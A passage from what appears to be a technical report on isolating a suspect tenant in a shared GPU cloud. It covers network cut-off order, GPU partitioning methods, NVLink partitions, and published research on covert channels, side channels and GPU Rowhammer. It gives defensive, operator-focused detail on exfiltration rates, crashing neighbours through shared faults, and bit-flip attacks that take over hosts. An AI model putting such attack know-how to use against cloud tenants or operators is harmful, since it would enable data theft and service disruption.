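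A's distributed job soon stops making progress. Netris, which sells network automation software, notes in *Multi-Tenancy In AI Clouds* (2026) that the step in which accelerators combine their results stalls when any of them drops a packet. Disconnecting one node could therefore stall a run that spans all 60. Training software usually waits, reports an error, and then stops or tries to restart from its last saved state.

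Cutting the backend alone can break up a large training run, but A's accelerators still work. The eight in each node can communicate over NVLink, so A could restart its work as 60 smaller jobs. It could also send traffic between nodes over the much slower frontend network. If A is answering users' prompts with a model that fits on one node, losing the backend might not affect it at all.

### Ethernet backends and BlueField Astra

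Spectrum-X, NVIDIA's Ethernet product for backend networks, separates tenants with VXLAN and routing tables, as on the frontend. In the design Netris describes, the switches enforce the separation. To isolate A, the operator removes from A's virtual network the switch ports that lead to A's adapters.

Oracle uses an older standard, 802.1X, to control access to its Ethernet backend. A server cannot use the network until an authentication service admits it, and Oracle's software then configures the switch port for the right cluster. This service runs outside the backend network, whereas an InfiniBand subnet manager is on the same network as the tenants and has to communicate with their adapters. Oracle points out that InfiniBand was designed for a single trusted organisation. An Ethernet backend therefore gives a hostile tenant fewer opportunities to interfere with the controller, although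 an operator can still misconfigure the switches.

NVIDIA's BlueField Astra, announced in January 2026 for its Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, extends the DPU's control to the backend network. Each backend adapter has a dedicated connection to the DPU, which sets the adapter's rules without involving the server's operating system. NVIDIA claims that even bare-metal tenants cannot tamper with these rules, and that for the first time the DPU controls all network traffic to and from the node. If this works as described, an operator could isolate A on both networks from one device per node. But an intruder who took over the DPU could also interfere with both networks. NVIDIA's announcement includes no test results, and the design does not help operators of older servers.

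### Paths an operator can easily miss

A and B may use the same storage system, so the operator has to cut off A's access without turning the system off. Netris describes a common arrangement in which the storage has its own VPC and each tenant's VPC connects to it through peering, a link that carries traffic only between approved addresses. The operator can remove A's peering without affecting B's. In another arrangement, the storage system has an interface inside each tenant's VPC, so blocking only the traffic that leaves A's VPC would not disconnect A from the storage.

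Data can also leave the quarantine through storage. If A's nodes can still write files, someone with a storage password might be able to download them elsewhere. The operator should revoke A's storage credentials but keep its data. This also prevents A's job from saving its progress. An operator acting on a doubtful order could allow one last save first, but this would give a hostile tenant more time.

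A's VPC may have other peerings. NVIDIA lets tenants create them, so the operator's staff may not know about all of them. Site-wide settings can give every VPC a route to certain shared services without peering. Some tenants also have private connections to their own offices or data centres.

Netris says that operators commonly peer tenants' VPCs with a VPC that holds the cluster management software. Cutting this peering removes the operator's usual way of managing A's nodes, but leaving it in place lets A's machines reach software that also manages other tenants' nodes. Netris relies on routing policies to prevent traffic from passing through that VPC to other tenants. The operator can still control power to A's nodes after cutting the peering, because the BMCs are on the management network.

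Oracle's security groups are regional, so if A rents machines in more than one region, the operator has to make the change in each.

Disconnecting a machine does not cancel the passwords and tokens stored on it. Someone with a copy may be able to use them from outside the cluster, perhaps to start new machines with another provider. Deleting A's signing keys in NICo does not affect passwords that other companies issued.

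### Disconnecting tenant A

Suppose the operator has an order to stop A from sending data out and to preserve the contents of its memory. The operator first records A's VPCs, peerings, storage connections and InfiniBand partitions in every region. It needs this list to find all the connections and to restore them if the order was a mistake. It then revokes A's roles, because NICo lets tenants manage their own networks and A could otherwise undo the operator's changes.

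The operator cuts the frontend next, including storage and peerings, because it is A's route to the outside world. Cutting the backend first would make A's job fail and alert A while A could still send data out. Even a 30-second wait for the DPUs matters, because a fast port could in theory send more than a terabyte in that time. An operator that can disable the frontend switch ports directly may be able to act faster.

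The operator then removes A's ports from the backend. If the main purpose were to stop a training run, the operator would cut the backend before the frontend or at the same time. In racks where NVLink connects several servers, the operator also has to divide those links.

Netris warns that networks often apply changes at different speeds, which briefly leaves isolation incomplete. The operator should therefore check every connection before considering A isolated, and can force off any node that fails to disconnect.

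| Connection | Change | Documented wait before the change starts | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontend, 60 DPUs | Move A's nodes off its VPC | Up to 30 seconds | Report from each DPU |
| Shared storage | Remove A's peering or storage interface, and revoke its credentials | None given | Failed attempt to connect |
| InfiniBand, 480 ports | Clear A's partition settings in NICo | Up to 60 seconds by default | Membership list in UFM |
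| Machines in other regions | Repeat the changes there | Depends on the region's systems | Separate check in each region |

The operator can't treat the last ten nodes this way, because moving a whole server off its network would also disconnect tenant C. A DPU can present several virtual network interfaces to one server, and Netris describes assigning each to a different tenant. If A and C have separate interfaces, the operator can remove A's and leave C's working. If their pods share an interface, the operator has to delete A's pods, and should do so while Kubernetes can still reach the nodes.

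## Vendor documents on dividing accelerators and the links between them

Deleting tenant A's pods on the last ten nodes might crash tenant C's work or leave it untouched, depending on how the operator has divided each GPU. NVIDIA offers four main methods: time-slicing, the Multi-Process Service (MPS), virtual GPUs and Multi-Instance GPU (MIG).

### Time-slicing

With time-slicing, programs take turns using the whole GPU. The operator sets Kubernetes to treat one GPU as several, which it can then assign to different tenants' pods. According to NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*, a pod may run any number of processes, and each process gets an equal share of the GPU's time. If tenant A ran nine processes on a GPU and tenant C ran one, A would get about 90% of the time.

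NVIDIA states that time-slicing provides no memory or fault isolation, and AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* gives a similar warning. However, NVIDIA's *Concepts* describes a GPU context, the GPU's counterpart to a process, as having its own address space and fault isolation. Time-sliced programs normally have separate contexts, so the warning may refer mainly to the lack of memory limits, which lets one program use up memory that another needs. Killing A's processes should therefore leave C's running in most cases, but NVIDIA doesn't promise this.

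Time-slicing also makes a quarantine harder to check. NVIDIA's standard tool for exporting GPU measurements cannot link them to individual containers when time-slicing is on. If a GPU is still busy after the operator deletes A's pods, those measurements won't show whose work is running.

### The Multi-Process Service

MPS lets several programs use a GPU at the same time. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS*, explain that a background server merges the work of all its clients into one shared GPU context. The clients keep separate address spaces, but a fatal fault in one client can terminate all of them. Kubernetes' *GPU sharing with Multi-Process Service* recommends MPS for "cooperating workloads", which a suspect tenant's and its neighbours' are unlikely to be.

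A fault on one GPU can spread to others. In an example from NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, one client uses GPUs 0 and 1. If a different client causes a fatal fault on GPU 0, every client on either GPU has to exit before the server accepts new work on them.

Liu and colleagues traced 19 kinds of fault through NVIDIA's driver and tested them on four GPU models, including the A100 and H100. They found that a program can cause a fatal fault just by trying to use memory outside its own allocation. If A were hostile and noticed that a quarantine had begun, it could use such a fault to crash C's work.

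The operator can also crash C by accident. NVIDIA warns that killing an MPS client with an ordinary signal while its GPU work is unfinished can hang the other clients or corrupt their work. Kubernetes sends such signals when it deletes a pod. To avoid this, the operator must first send the MPS server a command to terminate A's client. NVIDIA describes this command as safe for the other clients, and once it succeeds, the operator can kill the process normally. The command requires the host's process number for the client, which differs from the number inside the container. According to NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting Guide*, new clients cannot connect during the cleanup, but existing ones are unaffected.

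Newer software reduces the danger from faults. MPS can reserve fixed groups of a GPU's compute units for particular clients, and according to Liu and colleagues, driver version r610 adds fault isolation between these groups. An operator would need both the new driver and fixed groups that separate A from C. Liu and colleagues also built a prototype that modifies the driver to end only the client that caused a memory fault. For faults that NVIDIA's closed software handles, the prototype instead restarts the affected work from a standby process. In one test, this restored full speed in 355 milliseconds.

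### Virtual GPUs

A virtual GPU gives a virtual machine what appears to be its own graphics card. Software in the hypervisor shares the physical chip among the virtual machines, either by time-slicing or by giving each one a MIG instance. Each tenant has its own copy of the driver that programs use, but the host runs a driver that all tenants share.

The operator can pause or stop A's virtual machine through the hypervisor without interrupting C's. NVIDIA also lists live migration as a virtual GPU feature, and says it moves a virtual machine with a short interruption on supported hypervisors. If another server has a compatible GPU with free space, the operator could therefore move C there and then cut the power to the shared node.

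### Multi-Instance GPU

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides an A100's memory into eight slices and its compute units into seven. An operator can combine these slices into up to seven GPU instances, each with some of both. NVIDIA states that each instance has its own path through the memory system, including its own cache banks and memory controllers, so heavy use of one instance shouldn't slow the others.

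The operator can divide a GPU instance further into compute instances, which have their own compute units but share the parent's memory and data-copying engines. A tenant whose contract specifies "a MIG slice" could therefore get either a GPU instance or a compute instance. An operator should put A and C in separate GPU instances.

AWS's *Use multi-instance GPUs (MIG) with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* overstates the isolation between instances when it says that a workload on one cannot affect a workload on another. The instances still share a driver, and researchers have measured leaks between them in the laboratory. Dell's *PowerEdge XE Series* support notice describes two driver versions that could crash an entire server after the operator turned on MIG on its A100s. Bugs like this would affect A and C together.

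Removing A's instance should not affect C. NVIDIA's *Deployment Considerations* says that once a GPU is in MIG mode, the operator can create and remove instances without resetting the chip. NVIDIA's comparison of sharing methods says that MIG can be reconfigured "when idle", which probably means that only the instance being removed must be idle, not the whole GPU. An experimental feature described in Kubernetes' *MIG (Multi-Instance GPU)* creates and destroys instances for individual workloads, which would make little sense if every neighbour had to stop each time.

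When that feature's node software starts, it destroys any MIG instances it did not create, so turning the feature on during an emergency could wipe out C's existing instances. Where the feature is already in use, the operator should delete A's pods and let the software remove the instances, because manual changes can conflict with its records. Turning off MIG mode is worse because, according to NVIDIA, it removes every instance on the GPU.

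NVIDIA does not support NCCL, its main library for exchanging data between GPUs during training, on MIG instances, so A is unlikely to run a large training job on its slices of the shared nodes. Network adapters can still read a GPU instance's memory directly, so the operator has to cut A's network access on those nodes too.

### When the operator has to reset a GPU

A reset clears a GPU's hardware and software state, often without rebooting the server. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Node Triage*, no program can be using the GPU during the reset. If A's program leaves a shared GPU stuck, C also has to stop using that GPU before it can be reset.

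On an eight-GPU server with H100s or newer chips, the operator can reset one GPU without resetting the other seven. On an A100 server, this works only while Fabric Manager, the software that configures the links between GPUs, is running. Otherwise the operator has to reset all the linked GPUs together. Tenants in virtual machines may not have permission to reset a GPU. In that case, someone has to restart the virtual machine.

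Hardware faults can also force a reset. When an A100 confines a memory error to the affected program, NVIDIA requires only that program to restart immediately, and the reset can wait. If the chip can't confine the error, NVIDIA tells operators to stop work on the other MIG instances and reset the GPU. MIG therefore can't protect C from every fault in the chip. Estimating how often this happens requires fault records.

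The table shows what each action does to C when A is the target, according to the vendors' documents.

| Method | What A and C have separately | What they share | Killing A's process | Removing A's share | Resetting the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | GPU context | Compute units, memory capacity, driver | Usually spares C, without a promise from NVIDIA | No fixed share to remove | Stops C |
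| MPS | Address space, and compute units if the operator reserves them | GPU context, memory bandwidth, driver | Spares C after the termination command, but a plain signal may crash C | Requires every client in A's reserved group to exit first | Stops C |
| Virtual GPU | Operating system, and a MIG instance if the operator assigns one | Host driver, and compute units under time-slicing | Should spare C | Stopping A's virtual machine should spare C | Stops C |
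| MIG, separate GPU instances | Compute units, memory, cache | Driver, physical chip | Spares C | Should spare C | Stops C |

### NVLink and 72-GPU racks

NVLink lets a GPU use another GPU's memory directly. An NVSwitch is a chip that joins many of these links so that every GPU in a group can reach the others. NVIDIA's eight-GPU H100 servers contain four NVSwitches, and its Blackwell servers contain two larger ones.

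NVLink carries only A's traffic on A's 60 whole nodes, so the operator doesn't need to divide the links there. It does need to divide the links in an NVL72, NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack, if two tenants share it. Each of the rack's servers, called compute trays, holds four GPUs, and nine switch trays connect the GPUs. According to NVIDIA, each GPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second over NVLink. The operator can turn off one tenant's compute trays but must leave the switch trays on because every tenant in the rack uses them.

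### NVLink partitions

NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* describes how to divide such a rack. Each link belongs to one tenant and each GPU to one partition at a time. A partition can contain any of the nodes in an NVLink domain, a group of GPUs that NVLink connects, but cannot span two domains. GPUs in different partitions cannot communicate over NVLink. The operator configures partitions on the switches, so a tenant with root access to its own nodes should not be able to change them.

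Suppose A rents ten nodes in one rack and B rents the other eight. If the operator put A and B in separate partitions at the start, it can switch off A's 40 GPUs without changing B's partition. But a rack normally starts with one default partition that contains all 72 GPUs. If A and B share that partition, the operator has to divide the rack during the emergency.

NVIDIA warns that changing partitions disrupts workloads and recommends pausing users' work and scheduling a maintenance window. The default partition holds the rack's whole allowance for multicast, a feature that speeds up sending the same data to many GPUs. To create new partitions with multicast, the operator first has to delete the default one, which B is using.

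After changing a partition, the operator has to reset the GPUs or reboot the nodes before the GPUs report their new partition. In NVIDIA's worked example, a node still showed the wrong partition numbers after the switch had accepted the change. NVIDIA does not say whether the old connections keep working until the reset. An operator should test this in advance, because a reset destroys evidence in GPU memory. On bare metal, the operator may be unable to log in to run the reset command and would then have to reboot A's nodes, which would erase their main memory too.

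NVIDIA's repair procedure is a better starting point for a quarantine. The operator creates an empty partition named "Out For Repair" and moves a faulty node into it. A technician can then switch the node off and remove it from the rack. An operator could also prepare an empty partition for suspect tenants. A's ten nodes could still communicate inside it, though, so the operator would need to put each node in its own partition to stop a training run. NVIDIA doesn't say how long a move takes or whether the remaining nodes pause. The switch's command line moves one GPU at a time, but another interface can move several in one request.

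### When IMEX is enough

A rack also has a software control called IMEX, the Internode Memory Exchange Service. Before a GPU can use memory on another node, a program on that node has to export the memory and a program on the GPU's node has to import it. IMEX checks whether each operation is allowed. Nodes that can share memory this way form an IMEX domain. According to NVIDIA's *IMEX Channels*, an administrator can create channels that separate different users' memory within a domain.

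NVIDIA advises operators to consider whether they need NVLink partitions, because the scheduler and IMEX domains often provide enough isolation. Fixed partitions can also leave GPUs idle when tenants' needs change. With *ComputeDomains* at its default settings, Kubernetes creates an IMEX domain for each job and removes it when the job ends. Deleting A's job therefore also ends its memory sharing, provided the operator runs Kubernetes and A's programs have no root access to the nodes.

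The advice does not suit a quarantine of a bare-metal tenant. *Setting up IMEX*, a customer guide from the neocloud Crusoe, explains that the IMEX service runs on the compute nodes and shows customers how to check it. With root access to its nodes, A could restart or reconfigure the service, so the operator could not rely on IMEX to stop A's nodes from sharing memory with each other. The service on B's nodes might still refuse A's requests, but B's safety would depend on how B had configured it. A partition does not depend on what either tenant does, because the switches enforce it.

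Even in Kubernetes, the operator needs to know how IMEX is set up. In one mode, the operator runs IMEX as a permanent service on each node. All jobs in the same IMEX domain then share one channel by default, and deleting a job's ComputeDomain does not stop the service. A newer experimental option gives each job its own channel. Restarting the service can cut off A, but AWS warns that this disrupts every other job on the same nodes. AWS therefore requires that jobs on its large NVLink systems not share nodes.

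### AMD and Google

AMD connects its Instinct GPUs with links called XGMI and calls a linked group a hive. AMD's *GPU reset behavior on XGMI systems* warns that resetting one GPU in a hive may interrupt the others or cause errors on their links, depending on the hardware and firmware. On an AMD server, resetting a chip that only A uses could therefore disrupt C on a different chip. NVIDIA's documents describe a narrower effect for its recent servers.

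AMD recommends giving each hive to one workload where possible. The strongest arrangement it describes assigns a whole hive to one virtual machine, though AMD still advises operators to test whether a reset from inside that machine affects others. Containers offer weaker isolation. AMD also warns against relying on settings that hide GPUs from a program, since they don't limit the effects of a reset.

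An operator can also divide a single AMD GPU with SR-IOV, a standard that makes one device appear as several. Red Hat writes that SR-IOV separates tenants' drivers more completely than MIG does, but with more overhead. On AMD hardware, A and C might therefore be safer from each other's driver problems but more exposed to each other's resets.

Google rents out its own accelerators, TPUs, in slices, which are groups of chips joined by Google's high-speed links. Despite the name, a slice resembles an NVLink partition more than a MIG slice. If A and C have separate slices, stopping A's programs doesn't involve any chip C is using. The operator would still need to test whether resetting A's chips disturbs links or host machines that serve C.

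### The ten nodes that A and C share

Suppose the operator has used MIG to split each of the 80 GPUs on these nodes into two GPU instances, one for A and one for C. After blocking and deleting A's pods, the operator removes A's 80 instances so that nothing can start in them again. According to NVIDIA's documents, C's 80 instances should keep running throughout.

If one of A's processes does not end and leaves a GPU stuck, the operator can reset that GPU or cut the node's power. The reset briefly interrupts one of C's 80 instances, while the power cut interrupts eight, or 10% of C's capacity on these nodes. A's departure has freed half of every other GPU, so the operator could first create replacement instances for C there and move its work. C would still have to restart those programs, and A could not return to that space until C moved back.

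With MPS, the operator should not warn A, since A could crash C's programs. The operator should block new pods, send the termination command for each of A's clients, and only then delete A's pods. Deleting the pods first, as in the ordinary Kubernetes procedure, could cause the disruption the operator is trying to avoid.

With time-slicing, the operator can delete A's pods immediately, and C's programs should then get more of each GPU's time. But the operator cannot promise C uninterrupted service, because NVIDIA doesn't promise fault isolation. With virtual GPUs, the operator can pause or stop A's virtual machines but should leave the host server running, because C's virtual machines depend on it.

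## Laboratory experiments on leaks between tenants

An operator may cut tenant A's network connections on the ten shared nodes but leave its programs running, perhaps to preserve their memory for investigators. A could then try to get data out through the hardware it shares with tenant C, because one program's activity can measurably slow another's. In a covert channel, A's program causes slowdowns in a deliberate pattern. An accomplice who rents C's share reads the pattern as ones and zeros and sends the data out over C's working network. In a side channel, a spy learns about a neighbour's work from slowdowns the neighbour causes unknowingly.

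Both kinds of channel work only while A's code is running beside a neighbour's. They weaken a partial quarantine, but they stop working once A's code is stopped completely.

### Counters and a driver that MIG does not divide

In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) tested NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a 72-core processor to a GPU of the same generation as the H100. The GPU can read the processor's memory directly, but its own memory is faster. The chip therefore counts how often the GPU uses each region of the processor's memory. When a region's count reaches a threshold, the driver moves its data to the GPU's memory.

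The GPU has only 256 of these counters, and all MIG instances share them. If one tenant takes over a counter that another was using, the second tenant's count restarts and its data moves late. Tenants also share a driver that handles requests in stages, so one tenant's requests can delay another's.

The researchers ran the sender and the receiver in separate containers and on separate MIG instances. This is the strongest isolation available to tenants who share a GH200, because NVIDIA does not support virtual GPUs on that type of processor. Neither program needed administrator rights.

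The sender transmitted about 8,500 bits per second through the counters, with an error rate of 1.5%. Using two groups of counters at once raised the speed to 15,500 bits per second and the error rate to about 5%. The channel through the driver carried about 8,100 bits per second with an error rate of 4%, but it worked in only about half of the runs because the researchers could not control how busy the driver was.

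The same delays reveal what a neighbour is running. A spy program recorded them, and a classifier picked the most likely workload from a known list. It identified 25 GPU programs with nearly 94% accuracy and 20 language models with up to 94%. For 25 programs that ran only on the CPU, accuracy reached 89%, so a tenant can leak information without using the GPU. With Google's small Gemma 3 1B model, the spy program could also estimate how many tokens (word fragments) the model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

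These conditions favoured the spy, which chose from workloads it had already studied. In a harder test, Nazaraliyev and colleagues trained the classifier on a GH200 at CloudLab, a research facility, and used it on a GH200 with a different driver version at Lambda, a commercial cloud. Accuracy fell to 72%, still far above the 5% expected from guessing among 20 models.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but told the researchers it does not consider them a security issue. It said the leak is coarse-grained and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that the attack does not require a shared NVLink connection, because tenants can also interfere with each other through the driver and memory management. They add that a more refined attack could estimate, to within 5%, how many times a victim used a region of memory.

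The experiments revealed which model a neighbour ran and roughly how much text it processed, but not the text itself, so NVIDIA's point about coarseness partly holds for spying. It hardly applies to a covert channel, where the sender chooses what to transmit and can send a password bit by bit.

The researchers propose giving each MIG instance its own counters and isolating its use of the driver. The counters are part of the chip, so an operator can't divide them itself.

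### Interference across the H100's divided cache

Earlier experiments had found gaps in MIG. In 2023, researchers showed that instances on an older generation of chips shared a cache of memory-address translations. In 2024, *Veiled Pathways* reported channels between instances through parts of the GPU outside its compute cores, including one that used frequency scaling in the GPU's memory.

Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Behind Bars*, examined the H100, which has a newer version of MIG. They note that the 2023 attack worked only while a model was loading, and that, according to NVIDIA, the H100's generation no longer has that leak. They targeted the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that MIG divides between instances. Most cache attacks work by pushing the victim's data out of the cache, and they confirmed that one MIG instance cannot do this to another.

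However, one type of instruction, the memory barrier, still affects the whole chip. It makes a program's earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin. On the H100, a program triggers barriers whenever it starts a new task on the GPU, and these slow certain memory reads in other instances by about 0.7%. A program can detect this slowdown by timing its own reads, though an ordinary user wouldn't notice it.

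The covert channel carried up to 1,570 bits per second after allowing for errors. Other tenants' work adds noise, but the channel still carried between 770 and 930 bits per second with two other busy workloads on the GPU.

Barriers also expose language models, because a model starts thousands of tasks to produce one answer. From the timing of these tasks, Gu and colleagues could tell 20 models apart with about 94% accuracy. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens from one model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, they could determine the exact length 97.4% of the time. They assumed that the model handled one prompt at a time. When a service answers several prompts together, a spy can see the lengths of the answers but can't reliably match them to prompts.

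The H200 behaved the same way. On the older A100 and A30, starting a task does not trigger the barriers, so the covert channel worked but the spying did not. The newer version of MIG therefore leaks more in this respect. The results were the same with drivers released between August 2024 and July 2025, so updating the driver during that period would not have closed the leak.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA in June 2025. The company acknowledged the report, asked them to keep it confidential for three months and lifted the embargo on 13 October. The researchers suggest that a tenant could hide its activity by issuing random barriers from a second instance, or by combining its work into fewer, longer tasks. Neither measure helps an operator against a covert channel, because the sender wants the receiver to notice its activity.

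An operator may also struggle to detect these channels. Nazaraliyev and colleagues point out that existing detection methods read the GPU's performance counters, which MIG divides between instances. A monitor in one instance would probably miss an attacker in another, so they suggest monitoring from the host.

Putting tenants in separate virtual machines does not prevent leaks. In a paper for the 2026 NDSS security conference, Jin, Guo and Zhang spied on virtual GPUs through the address-translation cache. In a cloud setting, they identified websites that virtual desktop users were visiting and located hidden opponents in the video game Counter-Strike 2. Nazaraliyev and colleagues also cite an experiment called MIGraine, which showed leaks between MIG instances even when each belonged to a separate virtual GPU.

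### NVLink and network cards

Two tenants can affect each other without sharing a GPU if their GPUs share a connection. *NVBleed* (2025) demonstrated this over NVLink, using a server with P100 GPUs and a Google Cloud instance with V100s. Heavy traffic from one program slows another program's traffic on the same link. A covert channel based on this slowdown reached 70,590 bits per second, several times the speed of the channels between MIG instances, with an error rate of 4.78%. The attacker could even be in a separate virtual machine from the victim.

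This result may not apply to current clusters. The P100 and V100 date from 2016 and 2017, long before NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks and the partitions that divide them. Nazaraliyev and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, say the method depends on filling the link with traffic, which is harder on newer, faster links. The risk does not arise on A's 60 whole nodes, but if A and B shared a 72-GPU rack, the operator would need a new experiment to find out whether the partitions also block leaks through timing.

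MIG instances also share the PCIe bus, which connects a GPU to the server's processor. Gu and colleagues describe earlier attacks that detected a neighbour's traffic on this bus. Those attacks are sensitive to noise from other devices and work best when the victim moves a lot of data, as in training. A model that fits in GPU memory and only answers prompts uses the bus very little.

The experiments provide the least evidence about network cards. *PAGE404*, *Behind Bars* and *NVBleed* did not test a card shared by two tenants, although tenants A and C may share one on each of the last ten nodes. Two tenants on one card compete for its bandwidth and processing time, so a timing channel is plausible. An operator could test for one by running a program in each tenant's position, with one varying its traffic and the other measuring its own delays.

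### How much data a channel can carry

At 8,500 bits per second, a 256-bit encryption key takes about 0.03 seconds to leak, and one gigabyte (8 billion bits) takes about 11 days.

Errors reduce these speeds because the sender has to include extra bits that let the receiver correct them. Gu and colleagues calculate the usable rate with a standard formula, R × (1 − H(e)), where R is the raw rate, e is the share of bits that arrive wrong, and H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). With an error rate of 1.5%, H(e) is about 0.11, so the 8,500 bits per second fall to about 7,500. The table applies the formula to the other channels. The results are approximate because the formula assumes that errors flip single bits at random.

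| Experiment and channel | Hardware | Usable bits per second | 256-bit key | One gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues, one group of counters | GH200 | 7,500 | 0.03 seconds | 12 days |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues, two groups of counters | GH200 | 11,100 | 0.02 seconds | 8 days |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues, driver (in successful runs) | GH200 | 6,100 | 0.04 seconds | 15 days |
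| Gu and colleagues, memory barriers | H100 | 1,570 | 0.16 seconds | 59 days |
| *NVBleed*, NVLink | P100 and V100 servers | 51,000 | 0.005 seconds | 1.8 days |

A partial quarantine does little to protect small secrets but much to protect large files. A language model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes. Sending it through one channel at 8,500 bits per second would take more than four years.

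An attacker could shorten this time by using many channels at once. If C were A's accomplice and each of the 80 shared GPUs leaked 8,500 bits per second, leaking the model would take about 19 days. This is a worst case, because the channels on one server might slow each other down and the GPUs in the example may leak less than a GH200. But an operator that left A running for weeks during an investigation could not rule out losing a large file.

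The operator can make a leaked password useless by revoking it, which is another reason to revoke A's credentials early. But revoking a leaked key doesn't stop it from decrypting files that A copied elsewhere before the quarantine.

The simplest remedy is to preserve memory only on A's 60 whole nodes, where nobody else uses the accelerators, and to stop A's programs completely on the shared ones. That leaves almost nothing for a channel to carry. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that the GH200's counters can keep their values after a program ends if another program is still using the GPU. But 256 counters that each count to 256 can hold no more than about 256 bytes, and A can no longer add to them.

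### Bit-flips can cause damage that lasts

Stopping A's programs does not undo damage they have already done to memory. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that nearby rows lose electrical charge, which can flip the bits stored there. The program can thus change data it has no permission to access.

*GPUHammer* (2025) produced the first such flips on an NVIDIA GPU, the A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. The researchers found only eight flips in the four banks (sections of memory) they tested, and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. But in one test, a few flips were enough to cut an AI model's accuracy from 80% to below 1%, The Hacker News (2025) reported.

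NVIDIA recommended turning on its error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data. On these cards, ECC can repair one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detect two, but three can look like a single error, which ECC then repairs incorrectly.

In 2026, researchers made the attack much more powerful. *GPUBreach* flipped bits in the tables that determine which memory a program may use. This let an ordinary program read other data on the GPU and take control of the host server, even with an IOMMU in place. *GPUThor*, by Lin, Qu and colleagues, then found about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 for *GPUHammer*. Across the four workstation cards tested, the count ranged from 72,000 to 377,000 per gigabyte.

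With so many flips, some fall close enough together to defeat ECC. With ECC on, Lin and colleagues caused 94 errors on the A6000 that ECC detected but could not repair, and one that it missed. They also gained full control of the host after about four days of preparation. The server had only one tenant, but an attacker who took over a shared host could attack the other tenants on it.

Each uncorrectable error ends every program on such a card, and the card stays unusable until somebody resets it. The attack caused about one of these errors per hour. Lin and colleagues calculate that if each reset takes a cloud provider 18 minutes, the server loses almost 23% of its working time. A hostile tenant that noticed it was being quarantined could use such an error to end its neighbours' programs along with its own.

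Some effects remain after the attacker has gone. When a GPU detects an uncorrectable error, it permanently retires the affected row of memory and, after the next reset, replaces it with one of the memory bank's eight spares. Lin and colleagues used up all the spares in one bank within 18 hours, at which point the card qualified for replacement as defective. The card then kept using its weak rows, and the researchers could cause the same errors again even after resetting it.

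Corrupted data can also outlast the attack. If A changes a number in C's model while it is in memory and C then saves the model, the saved copy contains the error. Removing A doesn't correct the error, and if ECC didn't detect the flip, C has no warning. C would have to restore a copy saved before the attack.

These experiments do not show that the same attack works on the GPUs in large training clusters, which mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of GDDR6. *GPUThor* produced no bit flips on the A30, which uses HBM, or on several other cards, including the A10, L4 and L40, and it did not test an H100. On the A100 and later server GPUs, error confinement would also limit the disruption to other tenants. Lin and colleagues warn that errors that ECC misses would get past this protection, but none of these experiments produced one on a server GPU.

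The risk also depends on how the operator divides the GPU. *GPUThor* assumes that a cloud attacker and victim share a GPU through time-slicing. MIG's separate memory channels should keep A from reaching rows next to C's, although an experiment would have to confirm this.

Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about their attack in April 2026. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the company issued a security notice on 21 August and that the researchers planned to release their attack code on 15 November. The researchers advise operators not to share a GPU between tenants who do not trust each other. OSG (2026), a consortium that provides shared computing for researchers, warned its members that a driver update alone does not fix the problem.

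Not every operator had followed NVIDIA's earlier advice. Lin and colleagues rented three of their four types of card from a cloud provider that gave customers no way to turn ECC on. On those cards, a single flipped bit would change a tenant's data without any error report.

After stopping A, the operator should therefore check the record of memory errors and retired rows on every GPU that A used. A sudden rise is a sign of an attack, and a GPU with no spare rows left should not go to another tenant. A clean record is weaker evidence that no attack occurred, because errors that ECC misses do not cause the GPU to retire a row, and the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand. If a GPU that A shared with C shows signs of an attack, the operator should tell C to compare its recent saved files with older ones.

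## Measurements of how one tenant's fault or shutdown affects the others

Quarantining one tenant in a busy cluster and measuring the effect on its neighbours would directly test whether tenants B and C keep running. Nobody seems to have published such a trial, although a dedicated search might find one. The available evidence is indirect: operators have recorded what happens when GPUs fail by accident, researchers have measured how much jobs on one network slow each other, and cloud companies have measured how sharply power use falls when GPUs go idle.

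### GPU faults on the Delta supercomputer

The most detailed fault record comes from Delta, a research supercomputer at the University of Illinois. In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) analysed logs covering 11.7 million GPU-hours. They counted critical errors, which can interrupt a job or require repairs, and merged identical messages from the same GPU within five seconds of each other.

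| | A100 | H100 (in GH200 chips) |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 448 in 106 nodes | 608 in 152 nodes |
| Period | 895 days | 146 days |
| Critical errors | 14,821 | 1,821 |
| Average running time of a node between errors | 154 hours | 292 hours |
| NVLink errors | 1,922 | 0 |
| Memory errors the GPU failed to contain | 11 | 19 |
| Average time to return a failed node to service | 0.88 hours | 2.2 hours |

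Users submitted about 1.42 million jobs, and 3,359 of them (0.24%) failed within 20 seconds of a GPU error. Nearly all of these 3,359 jobs had encountered a memory-management error, which a bug in the job's own program can cause.

NVLink errors are more worrying for neighbours because they can spread. On the A100s, 42% of them affected at least two GPUs in the same node, and 17% of those affected three or more. Of the 80 jobs that encountered an NVLink error, 43 (54%) failed. Delta's staff still regarded most of these errors as harmless, perhaps because many occurred on links that no job was using. The H100s had no NVLink errors, which Cui and colleagues attribute to better hardware and drivers, though they add that GPUs may also log these errors differently now.

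Cui and colleagues traced errors between GPUs, and many of the affected pairs may have been working on the same job, so the 42% figure is not the chance that a fault on A's GPU will reach another customer's. Because they traced the spread only within a node, the figure also does not measure the risk to B, which has its own nodes.

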